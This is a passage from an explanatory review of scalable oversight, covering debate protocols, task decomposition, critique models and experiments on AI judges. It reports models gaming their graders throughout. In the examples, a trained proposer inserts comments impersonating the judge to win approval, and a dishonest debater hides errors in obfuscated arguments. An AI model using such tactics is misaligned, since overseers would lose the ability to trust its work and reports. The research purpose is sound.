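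The model learned to produce the feature that earned a bonus in six of eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. From then on, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. After training on medical questions with a bonus for self-praise, the model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after the same training without the bonus and 42.8 before any training. The model tended to find a feature sooner if its better early answers already had it, though six runs are too few to establish a pattern. If this holds more widely, the biases models find first may be the hardest to distinguish from good work. The researchers chose the size of the bonus, so the results don't show how strong such biases are in ordinary graders.

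A developer choosing a grader would naturally pick the most accurate one. But when Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on maths problems with AI graders that could see the correct answers, a grader's overall accuracy didn't predict whether the model would exploit it. Exploitation appeared only on hard problems. Their training method, which is a common one, compares each attempt with others at the same problem, so a single wrongly accepted attempt among many failures gets a large boost. (The researchers had deliberately taught the model some bad habits beforehand, because it almost never showed them unprompted.)

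Developers can also add a monitor that looks for reward hacking during training and triggers a penalty. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success during training, and that uncorrelated errors and robustness mattered more.

Random errors give gaming no reward advantage, which is partly why a grader's accuracy can be misleading. Suppose one grader is wrong 10% of the time at random, while another is wrong 3% of the time on ordinary answers but always accepts failures that have some unusual feature. Once the model learns to include that feature in every failure, the second grader accepts them all and *c* rises to 1. That grader is much worse to train against, even though it is more accurate on ordinary answers.

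## Why might debate and task decomposition let a weak judge oversee a stronger model?

A grader who has to score a whole piece of work makes mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. Developers can give the same grader an easier question, such as whether one line of a program contains a bug. If a second model reliably pointed to the right line, fewer disguised failures would pass, and the reward advantage of gaming would shrink.

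*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how much help a supervisor needs. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. They can't make an oddly built robot do a backflip, but they can recognise a good backflip. On harder tasks, they can't judge the result until someone points out a flaw. That criticism may itself be wrong, so they may also need someone to criticise it, and so on.

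### Breaking a task into parts

In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and others proposed in 2018, developers train AI helpers for the person who grades a model's work. Suppose a model has written a report on a drug trial. One helper might check the statistics, another might compare the report with the trial's records, and a third might look for earlier trials. Each helper has a narrower job than the model that wrote the report, so people can judge the helper's work more easily, perhaps with still simpler helpers. The person then uses the helpers' findings to score the report, and the developers train the report-writing model on that score.

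Iterated amplification, an approach that Christiano helped develop, uses decomposition to produce answers instead of grades. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, the model answers them, and the person combines the results. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. The improved model can handle harder subquestions, so the person can answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

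Task decomposition only works if the person can think of the right subquestions. Suppose someone wants the best of 1,000 holiday destinations and can compare only two at a time. Amplification, a form of task decomposition, would need a tree of comparisons about ten levels deep. Debate needs only two moves: one model proposes a destination, and an opponent is rewarded for naming a better one. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better.

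### How a debate narrows to one claim

In the debate game, two copies of a model each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, so one model's gain is the other's loss. Rewarding both models for seeming honest would be risky because they could agree on the same lie, and nobody has a separate test of honesty to catch it. After training, developers can skip the debate and use only the opening answer.

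Suppose one model recommends Alaska for a holiday and another recommends Bali. The Alaska model objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali model replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. A model that switches to Hawaii loses because it has abandoned its answer. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument and never lists everything that matters about Alaska and Bali. If both models argue well, the judge can learn from that one line which answer would survive every other line of argument. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate a professional's moves in the board game Go can still count the score at the end.

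Debate can help a weak judge only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They illustrate how this could work by counting prime numbers. Suppose a model claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. Its opponent asks for the counts below and above 500. The true counts are 95 and 73, so the model has to lie about at least one half to reach 169, and it says 95 and 74. The opponent picks the upper half and asks the model to split that too. After about ten splits, they are disputing a single number, perhaps 899, which the model has counted as prime. The judge sees that 29 × 31 = 899, and the model loses. A debate over a trillion numbers would need only about 40 splits.

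A debate in ordinary language could narrow in a similar way. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine one model writing a large change to a program and another reviewing it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function through that input, and the reviewer disputes one step, which relies on an existing code library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person can check which version the company runs without reading the rest of the code.

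### What the theorem proves

To find out how much debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, *H*. It runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without any help, *H* can settle only the questions in a class that computer scientists call P. If a model may offer one piece of supporting evidence, *x*, then *H* can also settle the questions in NP, where the answer is yes if some *x* convinces *H*. With an opponent, the answer to question *q* is yes if

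∃*x* ∀*y* : *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

In words, the defender has a statement *x* that wins whatever reply *y* the opponent makes. Longer debates add more alternating moves. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if doing so takes exponentially long. The proof is short because mathematicians already knew that every such problem can be written as a game like this one.

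The theorem assumes that both models play optimally, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake. It doesn't show that training would produce optimal play. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave the question of whether people are good enough judges to experiments.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is a newer paper on how much the judge has to read. In one debate it describes, one model writes down the result of every elementary step in a calculation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. For a calculation of about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step is in dispute and 3 more to check it. More generally, for any problem that debate can efficiently decide, the amount the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. In this proof, too,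 the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent can always find the wrong step.

### Arguments whose errors nobody can find

Real models can't always find the wrong step. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. The researchers found ways to deal with several dishonest tactics. For example, they countered ambiguous wording by letting a debater question the opponent's teammate, who had not seen the later part of the debate. But they had no remedy for "obfuscated arguments", which are so large that neither side can locate the error.

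A debater can defend a false claim, *F*, by hiding the error among many true claims. The debater picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims that *A* is true and that if *A* is true, so is *F*. Exactly one of these claims is false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether *A* is true can't tell which. The debater then defends each claim by splitting it in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. A judge who checks 20 of them at random has about a 2% chance of finding it.

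The honest debater can say only that there must be an error somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, and the judge has trouble telling the two cases apart. In one honest argument from the physics debates, the largest disagreement over any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which is probably too much to ask.

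This evidence comes from a small set of physics problems, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. Still, it undermines applying the original theorem to real models. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support an argument only if the argument is small enough to search for errors, or robust enough that only many errors would make it wrong. Iterated amplification has the same weakness, because if someone splits a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, the combined answer may be wrong, and nobody can tell without checking the whole tree of subquestions.

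### Writing out every step

One way to counter obfuscation, proposed by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, is to make one model write out all its reasoning in steps that people could check if they had enough time. The other model looks for a wrong step, and the judge checks only the step it picks. An honest model can then win with a realistic amount of computing, even against a dishonest model with unlimited computing power. Obfuscation no longer works because the steps are small enough for the honest model to check them all.

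The method allows for some disagreement between people. In one example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study because of a methodological flaw and predicts that 75% of human raters would call the flaw clear. If the opponent objects, raters vote on that study, and the model wins if the share who call the flaw clear is close enough to 75%.

The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to them. If a small change in the probability of each human verdict changes the probability of the final answer by at most *K* times as much, the number of judgements grows with *K*². For the most sensitive arguments, *K* is about as large as the number of steps, and the method saves nothing. Even a constant number of judgements can be large. With *K* = 1, the published version requires tens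 of millions of human judgements on one disputed step, though the constants in such proofs are usually much larger than practice would require.

The larger drawback is that the model can no longer skip most of the argument. A coding model would have to explain every part of its program in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The proof gives no guarantee for reasoning that is too long to write out or too intuitive to divide into steps.

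### Arguments that survive a few errors

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to keep the shortcut. In prover–estimator debate, the prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator only has to say how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose a prover uses four subclaims to support a false conclusion, and neither model knows which one is false. The estimator gives each a 75% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. If the prover bets that one of these estimates is too low, it gains 0.25 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.75 if it is false, so on average it gains nothing. To do better, it would have to know which subclaim is false.

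An honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer its own subclaims and its argument is stable. Against any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward down with limited extra computation. That extra computation is modest only if each step has few subclaims, because one factor in it is about 4,000 for four subclaims and a billion for ten.

An argument is stable if small errors in its parts have little effect on the conclusion. More exactly, suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If the conclusion then has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors coincide, the argument is ρ-stable. If a conclusion depends on 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100. If it depends on what most studies found, and two thirds of them found the same thing, ρ is only 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to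 be wrong to reverse the majority. (A 2026 revision changed the definition of stability to correct an error in the original proof.)

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This is safer than accepting incorrect arguments, but it rules out a lot of good reasoning. A long mathematical proof, for example, is very unstable because one wrong step can ruin it, though proofs are also among the easiest kinds of work to check by computer.

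*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Suppose people agree to accept a claim if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. The defender says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so the defender has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. A challenger who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 26% chance of finding a false statement. If the defender says only 50 papers support the claim, a single false statement could decide the matter, and a random pick might find it only 2% of the time. The challenger may then object that the argument is too sensitive, and the defender loses.

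If deciding whether a paper is sound takes further argument, the models repeat the process at a lower level. With *d* levels, the defender of a false claim loses with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 300 debates would expose the false claim 99% of the time. Checking everything could mean judging almost a million final claims.

The challenger doesn't need to know where the error is, so the defender gains nothing by hiding it. Honest play is the best strategy for both models on every question, whatever the other does. The prover–estimator result holds only on average over questions, and the estimator's best strategy may depend on the prover it faces.

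Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions can do substantially better. Any such protocol needs a number of judgements that grows in proportion to ρ^*d*. This largely supports Barnes and Christiano's conclusion that an argument must be small or robust. Doing better would probably require an additional assumption, such as a known pattern in how people judge, or a way to exploit the liar's limited computing power.

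### When the remaining questions are still fuzzy

These proofs all rely on human judgement being right, or at least representative of what people would say, once the question is small enough. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this holds for research. Splitting up the question of whether a model is safe soon raises the question of how much experiments on weaker models show. Experts disagree about that, and splitting the question further may not help. Decomposition is still worthwhile if the subquestions are easier to judge than the original, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

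Predicting how raters will vote, as in the caffeine example, handles disagreement among raters but not errors they share. If 80% of raters would make the same mistake, the model wins by predicting that 80% will make it. The models also influence which claim reaches the judge, so they can learn to steer towards questions that judges reliably get wrong. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could tolerate a judge who is wrong about a limited set of questions.

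An expert can also be right without being able to prove it to the judge. A physicist may trust a method because it has worked on hundreds of similar problems. To persuade a layperson, the physicist would have to build a much longer argument from simpler principles, and might not be able to find the errors in it. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could defend with such an argument.

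Some questions may have no single right answer for a debate to find. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected that early tests of debate used questions with clearly right or wrong answers, but many real questions need more nuance.

Debaters can also win by overstating probabilities. Suppose a business plan has a 98% chance of working. If the judge prefers the debater who put more probability on what happened, a debater who says 99.99% will beat one who says 98% in 98% of cases. Barnes and Christiano fix this with a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes, so that a debater does best on average by stating the true probability.

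A harder problem is combining several uncertain pieces of evidence. Suppose the plan seems at first to have an even chance of working, and then four encouraging findings come in, each twice as likely to appear if the plan will work as if it won't. If the findings are independent, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. If all four come from the same customer survey, they may count as only one finding, which makes the odds 2 to 1, or 67%. A debater who argues for 94% may still describe every finding accurately, in which case an opponent who challenges the findings one at a time will find nothing wrong.

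The opponent can instead challenge how the debater combined the findings. But the judge then has to decide how closely they depend on one another, and there may be no simpler question that would settle this. In 2018, Irving and colleagues thought debate would work well when the pieces combine by something as simple as addition, but they were unsure about other cases. Bowkis and colleagues think existing protocols still don't handle this problem satisfactorily, which especially matters for safety assessments that draw on many related studies.

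The newer protocols partly address the problem, since stability limits the damage from errors in the subclaims even when those errors occur together. But they require both models and the judge to agree beforehand on a rule, such as a majority vote, for turning true-or-false answers into a conclusion. With the four findings from one survey, the debaters disagree about the rule itself.

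## Do critiques and debates help judges reach correct verdicts?

The proofs about debate assume that one model can find the flaw in another's argument and that the judge will recognise the flaw once it is pointed out. Researchers have tested these assumptions by giving judges questions with known answers and comparing how often they are right with and without critiques or debates. In the experiments below, nobody trained the models on the judges' verdicts, so the results don't show how accurate judges would be once models learn to persuade them.

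### Critiques that point out flaws

The simplest kind of help is critique-assisted grading, in which a model points out flaws in a piece of work before the judge scores it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. People then looked for flaws in summaries, either unaided or with up to eight of the model's critiques. Some of the summaries were written by people who had planted a flaw and tried to hide it. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without the critiques and 45% with them.

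The critiques also made people less satisfied with the model's ordinary summaries. People found fault with 54% of these summaries when working alone and 78% when they had critiques to help them, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional faults were minor.

A critic can help only with the flaws it states. To test whether models detect flaws that they don't state, Saunders and colleagues had a model write pairs of summaries, then chose the better summary in each pair by two methods. One used the model's own estimate of whether each summary contained a flaw, and the other used its written critiques, with people judging how serious the stated flaws were. The estimates led to better choices than the critiques did, so the model apparently had information about quality that it didn't put into words. This gap didn't shrink in larger models, but on addition problems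 and reading-comprehension questions the critiques led to better choices. A model might also sometimes guess from a summary's style that it is bad, without detecting any particular flaw.

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used human ratings of critiques to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did, even though those reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about fifty minutes on each example.

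CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems far more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also included more false ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and made fewer false claims.

In the four-probability model, finding real bugs lowers *c*, the chance that a grader accepts a disguised failure, while inventing bugs lowers *a*, the chance that the grader accepts a real success. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between finding and inventing bugs would be best for training, because testing this would have required running the whole process separately for each balance.

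OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a reviewer had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that low. The comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's effect, since the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Still, some of the "flawless" answers contained serious errors that the first reviewer had missed.

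The code in these tests was short, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines, so the results may not carry over to long agentic work.

### Debates about a text the judge can't see

A critic can be wrong too, and debate gives the other side a chance to reply. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, argued about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. One debater defended the right answer to a question and the other defended a wrong one, and both could show the judge short, verified quotations from the story.

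The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert assigned to defend the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the errors after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, a mistake a more skilled debater might avoid. In 52% of the errors after consultancies, the consultant had obscured the evidence, and a more skilled consultant would probably be better at this. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

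Stronger models did better. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story, with AI debaters and both human and AI judges.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers also made the arguments more persuasive by generating up to sixteen versions and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone consultant was more persuasive. As debate's supporters had hoped, this suggests that persuasive skill helps judges reach the truth when an opponent can respond.

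But these judges didn't have the story, and the debaters could show them the relevant sentences. A judge can benefit from that without getting any better at evaluating arguments. An AI judge that read the story was right 92.5% of the time.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore included tasks in mathematics, science and logic where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were mostly weaker models. Debate again beat consultancy, but consultancy is a weak baseline because consultants have to defend a wrong answer half the time. Judges gained little or nothing from a debate compared with answering the question themselves. GPT-3.5 improved slightly, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse.

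Kenton and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they looked only at cases where the stronger model argued for the answer it believed. Judges were much more likely to reject a wrong answer after a debate than after hearing the model alone, though they were also somewhat less likely to accept a right one.

### Why wrongly accepted answers matter more than accuracy

Whether that trade is worth making depends on how the verdicts will be used. In the main example of the four-probability model, the first grader accepts 90% of successes and 50% of disguised failures, and gaming has a reward advantage of 0.24. Suppose a second, stricter grader accepts 60% of successes and 30% of disguised failures. If the model disguises all its failures, both graders are right 66% of the time, but the stricter one halves the advantage to 0.6 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.12.

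Because the second grader is strict, it also rejects a lot of good work, which gives the model less reason to succeed. But this only withholds rewards the model had earned, which does less harm than accepting bad work and teaching the model that bad work is good enough.

### When one critique is enough

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of debate in which nothing is hidden from the judge. One model, the proposer, solves a problem, and a second copy of it, the critic, says whether it agrees with the solution and why. After two rounds of further argument, a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. Neither side has to defend a position it thinks is false, unlike the debaters in most earlier studies.

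The researchers used 976 programming-competition problems from CodeContests+ and puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. Their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added competition mathematics. Programs or answer keys supplied the ground truth in every case.

The study compared debate with two baselines. In one, the judge saw only the problem and the proposed answer. In the other, the proposer also defended its answer, but there was no critic. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct answers with its performance on wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything gets a low score even if most answers are correct.

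| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Answer alone | With proposer's defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
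| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as successes for debate, because debate clearly beat the proposer's one-sided defence. In one of these, gpt-oss on maths, the judge did just as well with the answer alone. The defence had lowered the judge's performance, and debate only restored it. In the other four rows, the judge did better with debate than with the answer alone.

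Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings on puzzles and code, judges who read the full debate reached the same verdict as judges who read only that statement 94–99% of the time. At least on code, giving the judge a second independent solver's answer and defence instead of a critic didn't close the gap, so the benefit didn't come simply from using more computing power. The size of the benefit depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. For the larger Qwen pair on code, a simpler prompt cut debate's lead over a one-sided defence from 14 points to 7.

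In those same three pairings, debate reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 points and barely changed how often they rejected correct ones. In the example with two graders, lowering the first grader's *c* from 0.5 to 0.4 would cut the reward advantage from 0.24 to 0.18. (The wrong answers in the experiment were honest mistakes, though, and a model trained to disguise its failures might be harder to catch.)

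Elasky and colleagues argue that one condition for debate to help is that the critic is better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. In the two failures on code, the critic was no better than the judge. It isn't enough that the stronger model is better at checking solutions than at producing them, since that was true of every pairing, including the ones where debate failed.

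The judge must also check what the critic says instead of summarising it. The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and counted how often it had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, it did so 91–100% of the time after a full debate. With gpt-oss on code, the rate was 82% after a one-sided defence but 31% after a debate. The critic seems to have made that judge check less often. However, both conditions failed in both unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show whether each is necessary.

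The later post also casts some doubt on the second condition. The larger Qwen judge's recall on code, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges probably often rubber-stamped the critic's view, despite instructions to check it. If so, a developer could get much the same result by letting the stronger model grade the work directly, and would have to trust that model just as much. The critic and the judge also came from the same model family in every pairing, which makes shared blind spots more likely.

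A commenter on the post objected that the set-up "doesn't sound like adversarial debate, it just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning an ordinary AI grader with extra steps. The commenter argued that, to oversee models that may be dishonest, researchers need to test what happens when one side tries to win with a false answer. The researchers agreed that their version wasn't adversarial and said they wanted to test both adversarial and non-adversarial versions under training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an honest and capable critic can improve a weaker judge's verdicts, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a dishonest one.

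The same commenter worried that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject in balanced proportions, even at random. This objection is less serious, because plain accuracy also rose by 2.5 to 10.9 points in all five cases that the researchers count as successes.

### People judging contested claims

People bring prior beliefs to a debate, so AI judges are convenient but imperfect substitutes for them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim, citing sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63% to 70%, and both groups gained about 7 points. A single consultant left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 60%.

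That average doesn't show how persuasive a wrong consultant could be. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, about half of them changed their minds. Across all sessions where the consultant was wrong, judges sided with it about 63% of the time. In debates, the wrong side won only 30% of the time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, such as "mirror life", and about half the judges started with a false belief about their topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy didn't help. But 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and a grader that is wrong 42% of the time would be a poor source of reward.

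Some ways of using the verdicts worked better. A vote among several judges was correct 62.5% of the time, and weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy. Judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the sample. A developer could train only on confident verdicts, though this would probably leave out much of the work that most needs grading.

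The AI judges in this study had mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy improved from 85% to 90% when it read the debates. Accuracy for Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. This fits the idea that a judge has to be able to check the arguments it reads.

Both human studies compared debate with a consultant that was wrong half the time. Real models are usually right, and people who know this may defer to them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that a model was usually but not always correct, then had them discuss difficult questions with it. The model was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers. This didn't improve their accuracy overall, but it did help on the questions the model had got wrong, which matter most for training.

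In a second experiment, people could check the model's answers online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Participants working with the chatbot may have done well mainly by answering what they already knew and deferring to it on everything else, a strategy that stops helping once the chatbot can answer everything they can.

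The claims in these studies were contested or unfamiliar, but the experimenters could look up the right answers, so the claims weren't fuzzy in the way that research and strategy are. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) used subjective questions, so it could not measure the judges' accuracy. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic could help with fuzzier work by pointing out a hidden assumption in a research proposal or a confounding factor in an experiment, but they have not yet tested this.

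## Does training by debate stop models from gaming the judge?

The critics in those experiments gained nothing by winning. Training by debate, however, rewards the critic whenever the judge rejects the proposer's answer. A critic that starts by pointing out real bugs may learn that invented ones work just as well, and the proposer may learn to write answers whose flaws the critic misses. But training could also make critics better at finding real flaws, so only training experiments can show which effect is larger. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added almost nothing at test time, but did not examine whether rebuttals matter in training.

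### Early attempts

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic tried training models as debaters, but this did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to win debates about short stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could not read. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant, a model that argues without an opponent, to persuade the same judge produced no such gain.

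After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, while consultants seemed to quote less. Rebuttals contributed little, since judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading speeches for both sides by consultants who never saw each other's arguments. So the gain came mostly from evidence that the judge could not otherwise see. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

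### Google DeepMind's experiment

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate stops a model from gaming its judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The model played both roles in the debate under different prompts, writing a solution as the proposer and attacking it as the critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the researchers left unchanged throughout and that could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

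The judge voted eight times on whether the proposer's final answer was right. The proposer's reward, *r*, was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes favoured the proposer, it got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25.

With this split, the critic loses reward by being honest about a correct answer. If it concedes, all eight votes may go to the proposer and it gets nothing, whereas inventing a flaw that sways two votes gets it 0.25. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct answers, and it often did early in training but rarely did late in training. Critics told to argue against every answer ended up behaving the same way.

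The researchers trained the proposer on the right answers in one comparison run and otherwise used those answers only to measure results. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 77.3% in that run. When they trained the proposer alone against the judge, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. When they added a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the peak accuracy lost by training with the judge instead of the right answers.

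To track the judge's reliability, Kenton's team used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Here *TP* and *FN* count the right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* count the wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 70 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones scores 0.73. One that accepts 73 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones scores only 0.29, although 78% of its verdicts are correct. The coefficient fell steadily when the proposer trained alone, but held up for much longer when it trained with a critic.

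The two-point gain in peak accuracy is small and rests on three runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run on the right answers. The researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain the gain is. Keeping accuracy at its peak matters more, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't stop training at the best moment.

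Some of the stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, which would delay gaming even if the critic contributed nothing. Training a proposer alone at the same lower rate would show how much of the difference this explains.

### What the lone proposer learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic approving the answer. It did this in about 90% of cases 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all cases by 60%. It also wrote with unwarranted authority and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate runs, the proposer did not learn to impersonate anyone, though it still took unjustified shortcuts.

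Training against an AI judge can have this effect on much easier problems too. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on grade-school mathematics, with a copy of the model as the judge. In three of five runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, but no more answers were correct. The share of wrong answers it accepted (*c* in the four-probability model) rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. The other two runs showed no gaming.

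Learning to persuade the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. When Kenton and colleagues trained the model on right answers, its reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones. The difference was much smaller when they trained it on the judge's verdicts. They suggest that a weakness in the judge may be the same on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn a trick from the few tasks where it works best and then use it on all the others.

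### Weaker judges and players told to mislead

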